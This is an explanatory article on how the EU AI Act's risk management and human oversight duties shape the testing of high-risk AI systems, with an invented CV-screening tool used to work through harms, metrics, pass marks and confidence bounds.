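# How the EU AI Act's duties on risk management and human oversight shape the evaluation of AI systems

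## What the Act requires, of whom and from when

The Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act) is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. Legislators adopted it in 2024 as Regulation (EU) 2024/1689. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its rules take effect in stages until August 2028. The Act bans a short list of practices, including social scoring. Its heaviest rules apply to high-risk AI systems, such as software that sorts job applicants or helps to control a surgical robot. Most other AI systems face light duties or none. Separate duties apply to the makers of general-purpose AI models, the large models on which companies build many different products.

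Under the Act, a company that wants to sell a high-risk AI system will have to show, partly by testing, that the system is safe enough. The Act therefore affects evaluation, which here means any systematic test or study of how an AI system, or the people using it, performs. Developers have always evaluated their systems, but they mostly chose what to measure and whether to share the results. The Act takes away much of that choice for high-risk systems.

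### A method borrowed from product safety

Like existing EU law on lifts, toys and medical devices, the Act sets essential requirements, which state in broad terms, and mostly without numbers, what a product must achieve. For instance, according to the summary on the European Commission's *Article 15* page, a high-risk system must reach "an appropriate level of accuracy", which leaves the exact level open.

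Technical committees then set out the detail in standards. The European Commission, the EU's executive, requests a standard from the European standards organisations, and it becomes a harmonised standard once the Official Journal, the EU's legal gazette, has published a reference to it. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing from the Parliament's research service, explains that if a company follows a harmonised standard, the law presumes that its system meets the requirements the standard covers. This is called the presumption of conformity. Using the standard is voluntary, but a company that doesn't use it has to make its own case that its system complies.

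The last step before release is the conformity assessment, which shows that the system meets the Act's requirements. Some companies carry it out themselves, while others must use a notified body, an independent organisation that a national authority has designated for the work. A system that passes carries the CE mark.

This method may not suit AI. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, lists the risks that the Act adds to ordinary product law: bias, unpredictable model behaviour, poor robustness or accuracy, vulnerability to attack, and a lack of transparency. The Act also protects fundamental rights alongside health and safety. Standards committees know how to set a maximum surface temperature for a toy, but nobody has much practice at setting a limit on how often a hiring tool may wrong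 an applicant.

### Who carries the duties

Most of the duties fall on the provider. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, defines a provider as whoever develops an AI system, or has someone else develop it, and puts it on the market or into service under their own name, whether or not they charge for it. The deployer is whoever uses the system under their own authority in a professional setting. So the firm that makes the surgical software is a provider, the hospital that buys it is a deployer, and a person who asks a chatbot for recipes at home is neither. The Act also covers foreign providers that sell into the EU, and providers and deployers abroad when someone uses their system's output in the EU.

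A deployer becomes a provider if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or puts an ordinary system to a high-risk use. It then takes on the testing duties for a system it did not build. The 2026 amendment specifies what the original provider must then give it: sufficient technical documentation, an account of known limitations and failure modes, and technical access for testing and validation. In what looks like a generous exception, an original provider owes none of this if it has clearly specified that its system must not be changed into a high-risk one. A company that builds a hiring tool on somebody else's chatbot may therefore have to test it largely without inside information or access.

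Much of what follows depends on a system's intended purpose, which the Act defines as the use, context and conditions that the provider specifies in the instructions for use, technical documentation and sales material. Sales material can therefore widen what a provider has to test. If the instructions limit a CV-sorting tool to warehouse jobs but the advertising recommends it for every vacancy, the provider needs evidence for every vacancy. The Act also defines a system's performance as its ability to achieve its intended purpose.

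The Act exempts research, testing and development before release, except for testing in real-world conditions. A developer may run any internal tests it likes, or none, on a system it never releases. The duties apply to systems that reach the market, which must have undergone the required tests by then.

### Two routes to high-risk status

The European Commission's *Article 6* page sets out two ways a system can become high-risk. The first applies to products regulated by the EU laws listed in Annex I of the Act, such as medical devices. An AI system is high-risk if it is one of these products, or a safety component of one, and the product needs a conformity assessment by a third party. The Commission's *AI Act* overview gives an AI application in robot-assisted surgery as an example.

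The 2026 amendment narrowed this route. A system that serves only convenience, performance optimisation, user assistance or similar purposes no longer counts as a safety component, even inside a regulated product. But a system whose failure would endanger health and safety still counts, whatever its maker calls it. Providers who want to rely on the exclusion will therefore first have to examine closely whether a failure of their system would create such a danger.

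The other route is a list of uses in Annex III, in areas such as education, employment, credit, biometric identification and law enforcement. The Commission's examples include CV-sorting software for recruitment. Classification by this route depends much more on the use than on the technology, so the same language model is high-risk when a provider sells it to rank job applicants but not when it is sold to suggest recipes.

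A system listed in Annex III is not classed as high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm. The Act gives four cases: the system performs a narrow procedural task, improves the result of something a person has already done, detects patterns in past human decisions without replacing or influencing them, or only does preparatory work for an assessment. A provider that relies on one of these exemptions must document its reasoning before release and register the system. The exemptions never apply to a system that profiles people, as tools that score job applicants usually do. Profiling roughly means automatically processing people's personal data to evaluate them.

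The wording of Article 6 suggests that a provider cannot avoid high-risk classification by having a person review the system's output. The exemptions depend on the system's task and on whether it materially influences a decision, and a ranked list of candidates still shapes who gets an interview even when a recruiter approves it. On this reading, a provider that adds a reviewer keeps all its testing duties and also has to consider the reviewer in its evaluation.

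Providers who are unsure whether their system is high-risk can consult the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published on 19 May. The guidelines explain how the Commission interprets the main concepts in Article 6 and give examples of systems that should and should not count as high-risk. The Act required the Commission to issue them by 2 February 2026, but even the draft came out more than three months after that. Consultation on the draft ran until 23 July, and in September the Commission's *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* page still listed it as awaiting formal adoption. Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High Risk Classification 2026*, a blog post from a compliance vendor, reports that the Commission plans to adopt the final version by the end of 2026. The guidelines are not law, but the vendor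 is probably right that authorities will start from them.

### The seven requirements

Articles 9 to 15 apply to high-risk systems. Only some of these articles create testing duties, and not all of those mention a test.

| Article | What it requires | Testing duty? |
|---|---|---|
| 9, risk management | The provider must identify, estimate and reduce risks in a continuous process over the system's whole life. | Yes, expressly: the provider must test before release, against metrics and thresholds that it has set in advance. |
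| 10, data governance | Data sets for training, validation and testing must meet quality criteria, and the provider must examine them for bias. | Yes: it governs the test data and demands a search for bias. |
| 11, technical documentation | The provider must write a file that demonstrates compliance and lets authorities assess it. | No new tests, but test results become part of the proof. |
| 12, record-keeping | The system must be able to log events automatically while it runs. | No, though the logs supply data for later evaluation. |
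| 13, information for deployers | Deployers must get a system whose output they can interpret, with instructions for use. | Indirectly: the instructions report what the tests found. |
| 14, human oversight | The design must let people oversee the system effectively while it is in use. | Yes, by implication. |
| 15, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | The system must reach appropriate levels of all three, and the instructions must declare its accuracy. | Yes, in effect: nobody can declare a level of accuracy without measuring it. |

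Paragraph 6 of Article 9, on the European Commission's *Article 9* page, requires testing to ensure that systems comply with all "the requirements set out in this Section". Human oversight, covered by Article 14, is one of those requirements, so the Act implies a duty to test it, although the text on the Commission's *Article 14* page never uses the word "test". A provider that tests only its model's accuracy has therefore not done all the required testing.

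The Act's wording is deliberately loose throughout. For example, James Davenport, who convenes one of the working groups drafting the standards, quotes the rule that data sets must be "relevant, sufficiently representative" in his slides, *CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act Article 10 (Data)* (2025). Either the standards will settle what the data must be sufficiently representative for, and by which measure, or the provider will have to defend its own choice.

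An evaluation meant to meet the requirements of these articles differs from an ordinary technical one. An ordinary evaluation of the CV-sorting tool might run it on a few thousand old applications, compare its ranking with recruiters' choices, and report a score, perhaps next to a competitor's. A buyer learns which tool agrees more often with past recruiters, who may have been unfair, but not whether anyone should use either tool.

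Under the Act, the provider must establish whether the tool is safe enough for its purpose and the people it affects, using evidence that an authority can inspect. To do this, the provider needs to set a pass mark before seeing the results. It also needs to judge which errors do harm, because the Act defines risk as the probability of a harm combined with its severity. Many accuracy scores count rejecting a qualified applicant the same as interviewing an unqualified one, although the two errors affect applicants very differently.

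The system's intended purpose determines which applications belong in the test. The people to consider include applicants and recruiters. Article 9 requires providers to consider whether the system is likely to harm people under 18 or other vulnerable groups, and to take account of the experience and training they can expect recruiters to have. Providers must also record the evidence in the technical file, because an inspector cannot rely on undocumented results.

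A tool that leads every public ranking could still fail to meet the Act's requirements, while a mediocre tool could meet them if its provider restricts it to a use in which its mistakes are rare or do little harm, and can prove it.

### When the duties start

None of this binds the providers of high-risk systems yet. Under the original timetable the requirements would have applied to Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 and to AI in regulated products a year later. The amending regulation, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved both dates, partly because the standards were late. The main dates are now these:

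- Most of the Act's other rules have applied since 2 August 2026, and the first prohibitions since 2 February 2025.
- The requirements for Annex III systems, such as the CV-sorting tool, apply from 2 December 2027.
- The requirements for product-embedded systems, such as the AI in a surgical robot, apply from 2 August 2028.

Sources give different dates for the amendment's adoption. According to the briefing from the European Parliament's research service, the Council and the Parliament adopted it on 29 May 2026. According to the Official Journal, the Parliament voted on 16 June, the Council decided on 29 June, and the amendment was signed on 8 July. The European Parliament's resolution, *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026), also records the vote. The Official Journal published the amendment on 24 July, and it entered into force on 27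 July.

The amendment did not change the wording of Article 9 or Article 14, so the duties to test and to design for oversight are the same as in 2024. For evaluation, this matters as much as the delay. The amendment rewrote parts of only two of the seven articles. Article 11 now lets more small and mid-sized companies use a simplified form for their technical documentation. Article 10 no longer contains the permission to use sensitive personal data, such as data on ethnicity or health, which providers may need to find out whether a system discriminates. That permission is now in a new Article 4a, which extends it to deployers and to the makers of other AI systems. Strict conditions still apply, including that nobody may use such data for this purpose if synthetic or anonymised data would be enough.

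Other changes affect how the articles apply without amending their text. By 2 August 2027 the Commission must specify where product laws already give equivalent protection, and it may limit the application of Articles 9 to 15 for those products. High-risk systems that meet the conditions of the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, a law on the security of digital products, will count as meeting the cybersecurity part of Article 15. Machinery is now almost entirely outside the regime, and the Commission must instead add corresponding requirements to the EU's machinery regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028.

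The largest gap in the timetable concerns systems already on sale. If a provider lawfully puts even one unit of a high-risk system on the market before the relevant date, the requirements do not apply to that type and model until its design changes significantly. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design stays the same, but systems for private buyers have no such deadline. A CV-sorting tool that reaches the market in November 2027 could stay there for years without any of the required tests, as long as its provider does not change the design significantly. It is hard to guess how many providers will avoid such changes, given how often AI products change.

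## How risk management turns possible harms into tests

A provider cannot test for everything that might go wrong, so it needs a way to decide which harms to look for. Article 9 sets out the procedure. Carnegie Endowment (2024) describes risk management as a backbone for the rest of the Act. For instance, risk management helps a provider work out what level of human oversight is "effective" for its product, or which statistical properties make its data "appropriate".

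### The steps of Article 9

The "risk management system" in Article 9 is an organised process, not a piece of software. The provider must set it up, put it into practice, document it and maintain it. Paragraph 2, in the European Commission's consolidated text, divides the process into four steps:

1. The provider identifies and analyses the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety or fundamental rights when people use the system for its intended purpose.
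2. It estimates and evaluates the risks that may emerge under intended use and under reasonably foreseeable misuse. Such misuse is use outside the intended purpose that predictable human behaviour, or interaction with other systems, can produce.
3. It evaluates other risks that come to light in the data it gathers after release.
4. It adopts "appropriate and targeted" measures against the risks.

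Paragraph 5 requires the measures to reduce the risk until the residual risk, meaning what remains once they are in place, "is judged to be acceptable". This applies to each hazard separately and to the system as a whole. Because every measure changes the system, the provider has to estimate the risk again afterwards, so a single assessment shortly before release would not be enough. A provider that cannot reduce the residual risk to an acceptable level cannot lawfully release the system.

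The Act does not say when a risk counts as known or reasonably foreseeable, but a provider presumably cannot avoid the duty by not looking for risks. The press has reported for years on hiring software that rated women lower, so a provider of such software could hardly call that risk unforeseeable.

The steps are not quite consistent about misuse. Step 1 mentions only the intended purpose, although nobody can estimate the risks of a misuse that they have not identified. The duty to adopt measures also refers back only to step 1, while paragraph 5 requires providers to eliminate or reduce the risks from all of paragraph 2, including those from misuse. The wider reading, which covers misuse throughout, is safer and makes more sense, because the narrow one would require a provider to estimate the harm from a misuse but allow it to do nothing about that harm.

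Paragraph 3 limits risk management to risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through design, development or adequate technical information. Some recruiters may lose their jobs because of a hiring tool, but no change to the tool would prevent that, so the provider need not manage that risk. The provider must manage the risk that recruiters don't read the applications, because the design of the screen affects whether they do.

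Under paragraph 4, providers must consider how measures taken for different requirements affect one another. Deleting data on applicants' sex, for instance, may remove one cause of discrimination but also makes discrimination harder to detect. If another EU law already requires internal risk management, providers may combine the two procedures under paragraph 10.

### Testing before and after the measures

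Paragraph 6 requires providers to test both to find the most appropriate risk management measures and to ensure that the system performs consistently for its intended purpose and meets the Act's requirements. A provider that tests only just before release learns that its system fails but not why, and by then changing the design is expensive.

Paragraph 8 requires testing before release and, where appropriate, at other points during development. The provider must set "probabilistic" thresholds in advance, which are pass marks stated as a rate or probability, such as a maximum share of wrong rejections. Paragraph 7 also allows testing in real-world conditions.

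Providers must set test thresholds in advance, but they must also use testing to identify risk management measures. These requirements are awkward to combine because a provider can't set a threshold for a fault it hasn't yet discovered. One way to satisfy both is to start with a general metric, look for the causes of any failures, define a metric for each important cause, and then run the final test on fresh data. Reusing the data that revealed a fault would mostly show whether the provider had fixed those particular cases.

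Paragraph 5 also ranks the measures. The provider must first eliminate or reduce risks through design and development "in as far as technically feasible". For risks it cannot eliminate, it must add mitigation and control measures where appropriate, such as an alarm or a second check. It must also give deployers the information that Article 13 requires and, where appropriate, training. A provider that relies on a warning in the manual should therefore be able to show why a better design would not have removed the problem.

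### How the draft standard arranges the work

Article 9 contains little more detail than this. CEN-CENELEC's draft standard *AI Risk Management* (2026), numbered prEN 18228, is meant to supply the missing detail. CEN and CENELEC, two of the European standards organisations, released the draft for comment in May 2026 and warned that it is not yet a European standard and may change. According to its introduction, the draft builds on established product-safety methods. It also borrows some of its vocabulary from the risk management standard for medical devices.

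The draft links each hazard to a harm through a chain of four terms: hazard, risk scenario, hazardous situation and harm. According to iTeh Standards' *AI Risk Management*, a catalogue page that reproduces many of the draft's definitions, a hazard is a potential source of harm. In the examples below, the risk scenario is the course of events that exposes somebody to the hazard. A hazardous situation is a circumstance in which people, property or the environment are exposed to a hazard. Harm is injury or damage to people's health, or interference with their fundamental rights. The drafters took the definition of harm from an older product-safety guide and added the part about rights.

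With a surgical robot, the hazard might be an arm that can press too hard. In the risk scenario, the software misreads an image and moves the arm. The hazardous situation is that the arm is against an artery, and the harm is bleeding. Engineers could limit the arm's force, improve the image recognition or give the surgeon a faster way to stop the arm. Each measure interrupts this sequence at a different point and needs a different test.

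The contents list in DIN's *AI Risk Management* (2026), the German standards institute's edition of the draft, puts risk analysis first, followed by risk evaluation, testing and risk control. The draft places foreseeable misuse under risk identification, which closes the gap in the Act's first step. Although testing comes before the clauses on measures, the provider has to produce evidence again afterwards, because risk control includes verifying each measure and evaluating the residual risk. A separate clause covers the overall residual risk.

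Two of the definitions matter especially for evaluators. A test plan describes in detail the goals of the tests and the means and schedule for achieving them. It is part of the risk management file, so an inspector can compare the tests the provider planned with those it ran. Verification means confirming, with objective evidence, that specified requirements have been met. The evidence can come from a test, an inspection, a calculation or a review of documents.

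Verifying that a measure is in place therefore does not show that it reduces harm. For example, an inspector can quickly confirm that a hiring tool displays a warning, but finding out whether recruiters act on it takes an experiment.

### Three harms from a CV-screening tool

The CV-sorting tool from the previous section serves as a worked example here. The tool and all its figures are invented. A provider sells this CV-screening tool to employers for filling warehouse and office jobs. It scores each application, ranks the applicants and marks those it classifies as unqualified as "not recommended". A recruiter sees the list, can open any CV and decides whom to interview. Under the instructions, recruiters must read every CV before they reject anyone.

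The provider identifies three harms, among others, and traces each one back to a hazard:

| | Wrongful rejection | Unequal rejection | Unread rankings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard | The software misreads some CV layouts and loses part of the work history. | The model has learned from past hiring decisions to mark down career breaks. | A ranked list tempts busy recruiters to rely on it. |
| Risk scenario | A qualified applicant sends a CV in two columns, and the tool scores only one of them. | A qualified woman applies after two years of parental leave. | A recruiter with 200 applications and one afternoon invites the top ten and rejects the rest unopened. |
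| Hazardous situation | The applicant's chance of an interview depends on half a CV. | Her chance of an interview depends on a score that counts the leave against her. | Applicants depend on a ranking whose mistakes nobody will correct. |
| Harm | The applicant loses the chance of a job they could do. | Women lose interviews more often than equally qualified men. | Applicants lose the human check that should have caught the tool's mistakes. |

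To test for wrongful rejection, the provider needs to know which applicants were qualified. Past hiring decisions may have been wrong or unfair, so experienced recruiters judge 2,000 old applications against the advertised requirements without seeing the tool's scores. They find 800 applicants qualified, and the tool has marked 96 of these, or 12 per cent, as not recommended.

The provider then looks at the 96 cases and finds that the software misread the layout in 40 of them. It changes the design by repairing the part that reads the files. It also adds a control for any file the tool still cannot read, which now goes to a recruiter without a score. The provider retests the tool on a new set of applications, including 800 from qualified applicants. The tool now wrongly marks 56 of these, or 7 per cent.

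The same data can also be used to test for unequal rejection. Half of the qualified applicants in each set are women. In the first test, the tool wrongly marked 16 per cent of the women and 8 per cent of the men. After the repair, the figures were 9 and 5 per cent. Both groups are better off, but a qualified woman is still almost twice as likely as a qualified man to be wrongly marked, which a provider that watched only the overall rate would have missed.

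To find the cause, the provider copies several hundred CVs and changes one detail in each copy, such as the first name or a two-year gap. Changing the name makes no difference to the score, but adding a gap lowers it. The provider retrains the model without information about gaps and repeats the whole test on fresh applications, since retraining may have changed other things. The tool now wrongly marks down 7 per cent of qualified women and 6 per cent of qualified men, or 6.5 per cent overall. The rate for men has risen slightly, though with 400 people in each group a difference of one percentage point may be due to chance. If the increase is real, the provider has made the tool fairer but slightly worse for qualified men, and it needs to record why it thinks that is right.

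Recruiters may rely on the tool's rankings without reading the CVs. This is misuse, because the instructions tell them to read every CV, but it is very predictable. Testing the model alone would not reveal it, so the provider has to test people. It gives each of 30 recruiters a realistic workload that includes 100 applications marked as not recommended, 10 of which come from qualified applicants whom the tool has marked wrongly. The recruiters open 15 per cent of the marked applications and correct the tool's mistake for 30 of the 300 qualified applicants, or 10 per cent.

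Under the ranking of measures, the provider has to consider changing the design first, even though a sterner warning in the manual would be cheaper. It removes a button that rejects all the marked applicants at once, and then adds a short training course. In a retest with 30 other recruiters, the share of marked applications they open rises from 15 to 60 per cent, and they rescue 60 of the 300 qualified applicants (20 per cent). They open four times as many applications but rescue only twice as many people, which suggests that they click through many CVs without reading them properly. If the provider had counted only opened applications, the changes would have looked much more effective than they were.

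The harms also have to be evaluated together. In the draft's definition of risk, the probability of a harm includes the possibility of avoiding or limiting it, so the recruiters' performance belongs in the calculation:

final wrongful rejections = tool's wrongful marks × share that recruiters fail to correct

With the figures from the last retests, this gives 6.5 per cent × 0.8 = 5.2 per cent. If the provider had assumed that recruiters follow the instructions and catch every mistake, the result would have been zero. Even the 5.2 per cent figure assumes that recruiters correct real mistakes about as often as those in the experiment, and that they correct mistakes against women as readily as mistakes against men. If they don't, the tool and the recruiters together could treat women much worse than the tool does alone. This is a good reason to evaluate the overall residual risk separately instead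 of checking off hazards one by one.

### Who decides what is acceptable

If 100,000 qualified people a year apply through this tool, about 5,200 of them lose their chance of an interview because of an error. The Act does not determine whether that is acceptable, and neither will the standard if it keeps its present scope. The draft requires providers to establish objective criteria for acceptable risk, but it "does not specify acceptable risk levels".

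The draft limits the provider's freedom in setting the criteria. It defines acceptable risk as the level accepted in a given context "based on the current values of society", and notes that consultation, including with affected people, is useful for setting them. But the provider's own staff still have to turn those values into a percentage.

This flexibility is defensible because the same standard has to cover hiring tools, surgical robots and credit scoring, and no single figure would make sense for all of them. Even within hiring, a 5 per cent error rate has different consequences when applicants can ask for a second look. *Risk, reasonableness, and residual harm under the EU AI Act* proposes criteria for matching controls to how severe and how uncertain a risk is.

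Fraser and Bello y Villarino (2023) argue in *Acceptable Risks in Europe's Proposed AI Act* that a strict general rule also has problems. The Commission's original 2021 proposal would have required providers to reduce risks "as far as possible" through design and development. The same phrase appears in European law on medical devices, where the Commission had insisted that manufacturers disregard cost. This created uncertainty about where to stop reducing risk, as an industry group for notified bodies reported. Some consultants told their clients to keep the economic analysis in a separate document, so the rule encouraged companies to hide how they made their decisions.

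Such a rule can ignore usefulness as well as cost. Fraser and Bello y Villarino cite guidance on electrosurgical equipment, which would be safer but useless if its power were lowered below the effective level. Similarly, if the CV-screening tool recommended every applicant, it would never reject a qualified person, but nobody would have a reason to buy it.

Fraser and Bello y Villarino therefore preferred the European Parliament's amendments, which introduced reasonableness. In negligence law, a court that asks whether a precaution was reasonable considers how likely and severe the harm was, what the precaution would have cost, and how much it would have reduced the activity's usefulness. They also saw promise in the safety engineering principle that risks must be "as low as reasonably practicable". Under it, companies may generally skip a precaution only if its burden is grossly disproportionate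 to the risk, so doubts count in favour of safety.

The final Act adopted only some of the Parliament's amendments that Fraser and Bello y Villarino describe. Providers need to identify only "reasonably foreseeable" risks, their measures must be "appropriate and targeted", and they must reduce risks by design as far as "technically feasible". All three phrases match the Parliament's version. But the final Article 9 omits the Parliament's requirements that the residual risk be "reasonably judged to be acceptable" and that providers weigh measures against the system's benefits and, where relevant, involve experts and outside stakeholders.

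As a result, it remains unclear whether cost limits the measures a provider must take. Suppose the employer's software could block each rejection until two recruiters had each spent two minutes on the CV. This is technically feasible, but for 120 marked applications it would take eight hours of work per vacancy. On a literal reading of paragraph 5, the provider may have to build it in. On a looser reading, a measure that takes this much work is not "appropriate". Fraser and Bello y Villarino had warned that "technically feasible" would be workable only if read together with the reasonableness language elsewhere in the article, and some of that language is now missing. The looser reading seems more likely to prevail, because few providers could sell a product under the literal one, but no provider can be sure yet.

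The main objection to flexibility is that it lets companies decide how much harm to other people's rights is tolerable. Fraser and Bello y Villarino favour reasonableness, but concede that commercial providers have an interest in resolving doubts in ways that lower their costs. They cite Google's announcement that it would "recalibrate" the level of AI risk it accepts, for what they describe as the purely commercial reason that it did not want to fall behind OpenAI. They also doubt that standards bodies should decide instead, because people from the technology industry, who have little experience with human rights, dominate those bodies.

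Others raise this objection to the Act as a whole. Smuha and Yeung argue in *The European Union's AI Act* that many of the Act's key provisions delegate critical regulatory tasks largely to providers, without adequate oversight or redress. The Weizenbaum Institute's *Position Paper on European AI Regulation* warns of power shifting to private actors and calls for independent audits of high-risk systems.

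An auditor can check whether the provider set its criteria before testing, whether they are objective and whether the system meets them. But if the provider has decided that wrongly rejecting 10 per cent of qualified applicants is acceptable, the auditor has no official figure to compare that with. A better benchmark might be the performance of recruiters who work without the tool. If they wrongly reject 15 per cent of qualified applicants, a tool that wrongly rejects 5.2 per cent looks like an improvement. The tool could still concentrate its mistakes on one group, however, even if it makes fewer than the recruiters do.

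### Whether rights can be weighed like injuries

A more basic doubt is whether probability and severity are the right measures for rights at all. Product safety law deals mostly with injuries. *The European approach to regulating AI through technical standards* (Gornet and Maxwell, 2024) points out that CE marking and harmonised standards had never before been used to attest compliance with fundamental rights. *Forget the Facts, Aim for the Rights* (Grozdanovski and De Cooman) says that the risks covered by the original proposal are threats to human rights, which are difficult to quantify, rather than scientifically measurable threats of physical harm.

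Anita Prinzie raised the same difficulty in *Managing the safety, health and fundamental right risks of AI systems*, a post on an online forum about standards. According to Prinzie, many methods exist for defining acceptable risks to health and safety, but methods for fundamental rights are lacking. Prinzie gives the example of a system that wrongly rejects a student and so may infringe the right to education, and writes that the system's benefits typically cannot make up for this. If that is correct, weighing risks against benefits works for a surgical instrument but not for fundamental rights.

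The draft standard partly recognises this, since it does not require severity to be a number. An interference with a right need not cause any loss, and the affected person may not know about it, as with covert surveillance. A provider therefore cannot judge the severity of such harms by counting complaints. The draft also separates absolute rights, which nobody may ever limit, from qualified rights, which the law allows to be limited under certain conditions. For an absolute right, it is hard to see how any rate of violations could be acceptable. For a qualified right, the first question is whether the interference meets those conditions, and a low probability of interference does not show that it does.

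Some fundamental rights bind only the state, and a private employer may generally choose among applicants as it likes, provided it does not discriminate. When the employer is a private company, it is therefore uncertain whether wrongful rejection by the CV-screening tool is a "harm" in the draft's sense, but unequal rejection of women clearly is. A careful provider would test for both, because a tool that overlooks qualified people fails at its intended purpose.

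The doubt about measurement is only partly justified. Evaluators can measure how often the tool rejects qualified women and how often it rejects qualified men, and without those figures an argument about discrimination would rest on guesswork. But the figures cannot settle whether a difference between those rates is lawful, and unlawful discrimination remains unlawful even if the provider finds the residual risk acceptable.

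Even the probability can be misleading if the provider calculates it per decision. Suppose that a qualified person applies for five jobs at employers that all use the CV-screening tool, which wrongly marks 6.5 per cent of qualified applicants. If its mistakes were random, the chance of being marked all five times would be 0.065 to the fifth power, or about one in a million. But software tends to make the same mistake about the same CV. If the mistakes are fully consistent, 65,000 in a million qualified applicants are marked every time they apply. The error rate per decision is the same in both cases, so a provider needs to run several applications from the same people through the tool to find out whether its mistakes are random or consistent.

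## Which metrics are used and how pass marks are set

Article 9 requires testing against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds", but the Act specifies neither, so a provider that knows which harms to look for still has to choose both. A metric is a quantity that a test measures, such as the share of qualified applicants whom a hiring tool rejects, and a threshold is the result that would be good enough.

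### Why the provider must choose first

Suppose the CV-screening tool sorts 1,000 applications, 100 of them from qualified people. It recommends 80 of the qualified applicants and 40 of the unqualified ones, and marks the other 880 as "not recommended". The provider can describe this one result in several ways:

| Metric | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Statistical accuracy: share of all decisions that are right | 940 of 1,000 | 94% |
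| Specificity: share of unqualified applicants whom the tool marks | 860 of 900 | 96% |
| Share of marked applicants who really are unqualified | 860 of 880 | 98% |
| Recall: share of qualified applicants whom the tool recommends | 80 of 100 | 80% |
| Precision: share of recommended applicants who are qualified | 80 of 120 | 67% |

Every figure is correct. A sales department would probably pick the 98 per cent figure, even though the tool rejected one in five qualified applicants.

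A pass mark of "at most 5 per cent wrongful rejections" doesn't specify what the percentage is of. Suppose a screening tool rejects 880 applicants, including 20 of the 100 who are qualified. The tool passes at 2.3 per cent if the provider divides those 20 by all 880 rejections, but fails at 20 per cent if it divides them by the 100 qualified applicants. The provider therefore also has to fix the denominator in advance, along with a way to tell who is qualified.

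The threshold needs the same protection. A provider that has already seen an error rate of 6.5 per cent can easily argue that 7 per cent is acceptable. It could also repeat the test until the tool passes. At 95 per cent confidence, a tool whose true error rate is exactly at the limit has up to a 5 per cent chance of passing any one test. If the provider runs ten tests on fresh samples and reports only the best, the chance of a pass rises to as much as 40 per cent. Article 9 does not require the provider to file its choices with anyone before testing, so an inspector would need dated records, including a log of every run.

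### What accuracy means in the Act

In machine learning, accuracy usually means the share of correct decisions, but the Act uses the word more broadly. *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues, 2026) cites the Commission's request for standards, which describes accuracy as a system's capability to perform its task and distinguishes it from the statistical measure. A provider can therefore meet the accuracy requirement with recall, precision or another metric that fits the system's purpose.

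Statistical accuracy is often a poor metric. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues describe an app that claims to detect melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, with 99.8 per cent accuracy. Melanoma is so rare in the general population that an app that always answered "no melanoma" could score about as well. In the hiring example, a tool that rejected all 1,000 applicants would be 90 per cent accurate.

Recall and precision avoid that problem, but improving one can lower the other. If the provider lowers the score an applicant needs, the tool might recommend 95 of the 100 qualified people and 200 of the 900 unqualified ones. Recall rises from 80 to 95 per cent, while precision falls from 67 to 32 per cent and statistical accuracy from 94 to 79.5 per cent. The F1 score, an average of precision and recall, falls from 0.73 to 0.48. A provider that relied on accuracy or F1 would therefore reject this change,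 even though it reduces the number of qualified people wrongly rejected from 20 to 5.

Whether the change is worthwhile depends on the harm. *Lost in Vagueness* (Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues, 2025) compares two video systems. Precision matters more in a filter that selects harmless videos for children, because losing some acceptable videos is better than showing a harmful one. A shop that wants to catch most shoplifters may accept false alarms in exchange for higher recall. For the CV-screening tool, recall measures the harm to applicants directly, but a recruiter who receives 295 recommendations instead of 120 may read them less carefully.

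Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues identify four choices: which metrics to use, how to balance them, which data to measure them on, and where to set the threshold. They call these choices "techno-normative" because each is a technical decision that also settles whose errors matter. They worry that providers will fall back on the model comparisons common in machine learning research. That worry seems fair, since running a public benchmark is much easier than finding out which warehouse applicants were qualified.

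Averages also don't show how a system performs for individual people, which is the subject of *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (2026). Predictive multiplicity means that models with the same overall error rate disagree about particular cases. A provider could train ten equally accurate versions of the CV-screening tool and count the applicants whose result depends on the version. If an applicant passes in five versions and fails in the other five, a rejection has more to do with chance in training than with the CV. The count misses mistakes that all ten versions share, so the provider still needs the ordinary error rate.

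### Working out whether the tool passes

An error rate alone cannot show that a system meets its threshold, because any test covers only a sample. The provider also needs a confidence level, which the Act does not set, to limit how often an unsafe system would pass by chance.

Suppose the provider requires 95 per cent confidence that the tool wrongly marks at most 5 per cent of qualified applicants "not recommended" before any recruiter reviews their applications. The version in the previous section, which wrongly marked 6.5 per cent, would fail. The provider then improves the tool and tests it again on new applications from people known to be qualified.

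The simplest case is a test without any errors. If the true error rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no error in *n* independent cases is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The provider needs enough cases to make that chance at most 5 per cent when *p* is 5 per cent:

0.95ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so *n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.95 = 58.4

So 59 cases are enough if the tool makes no mistakes. The test is small but strict, since a tool that wrongly rejects only 1 per cent of qualified applicants would fail it about 45 per cent of the time.

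When there are errors, the provider calculates an upper confidence bound. This is the highest true error rate that could still, with a probability of 5 per cent, produce so few errors. With *k* errors in *n* cases, the upper bound *p* solves this equation:

Σ C(*n*, *i*) · *p*ⁱ · (1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = 0.05, summed over *i* = 0, 1, …, *k*

C(*n*, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* cases out of *n*. The left-hand side is the probability of seeing *k* errors or fewer. Any statistics program can solve the equation, and the tool passes if the bound is no higher than 5 per cent.

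| Qualified applicants tested | Errors | Observed rate | Upper bound | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 59 | 0 | 0% | 4.95% | Pass |
| 1,000 | 35 | 3.5% | 4.6% | Pass |
| 100 | 4 | 4% | 8.9% | Fail |
| 100 | 1 | 1% | 4.7% | Pass |
| 20 | 0 | 0% | 13.9% | Fail |

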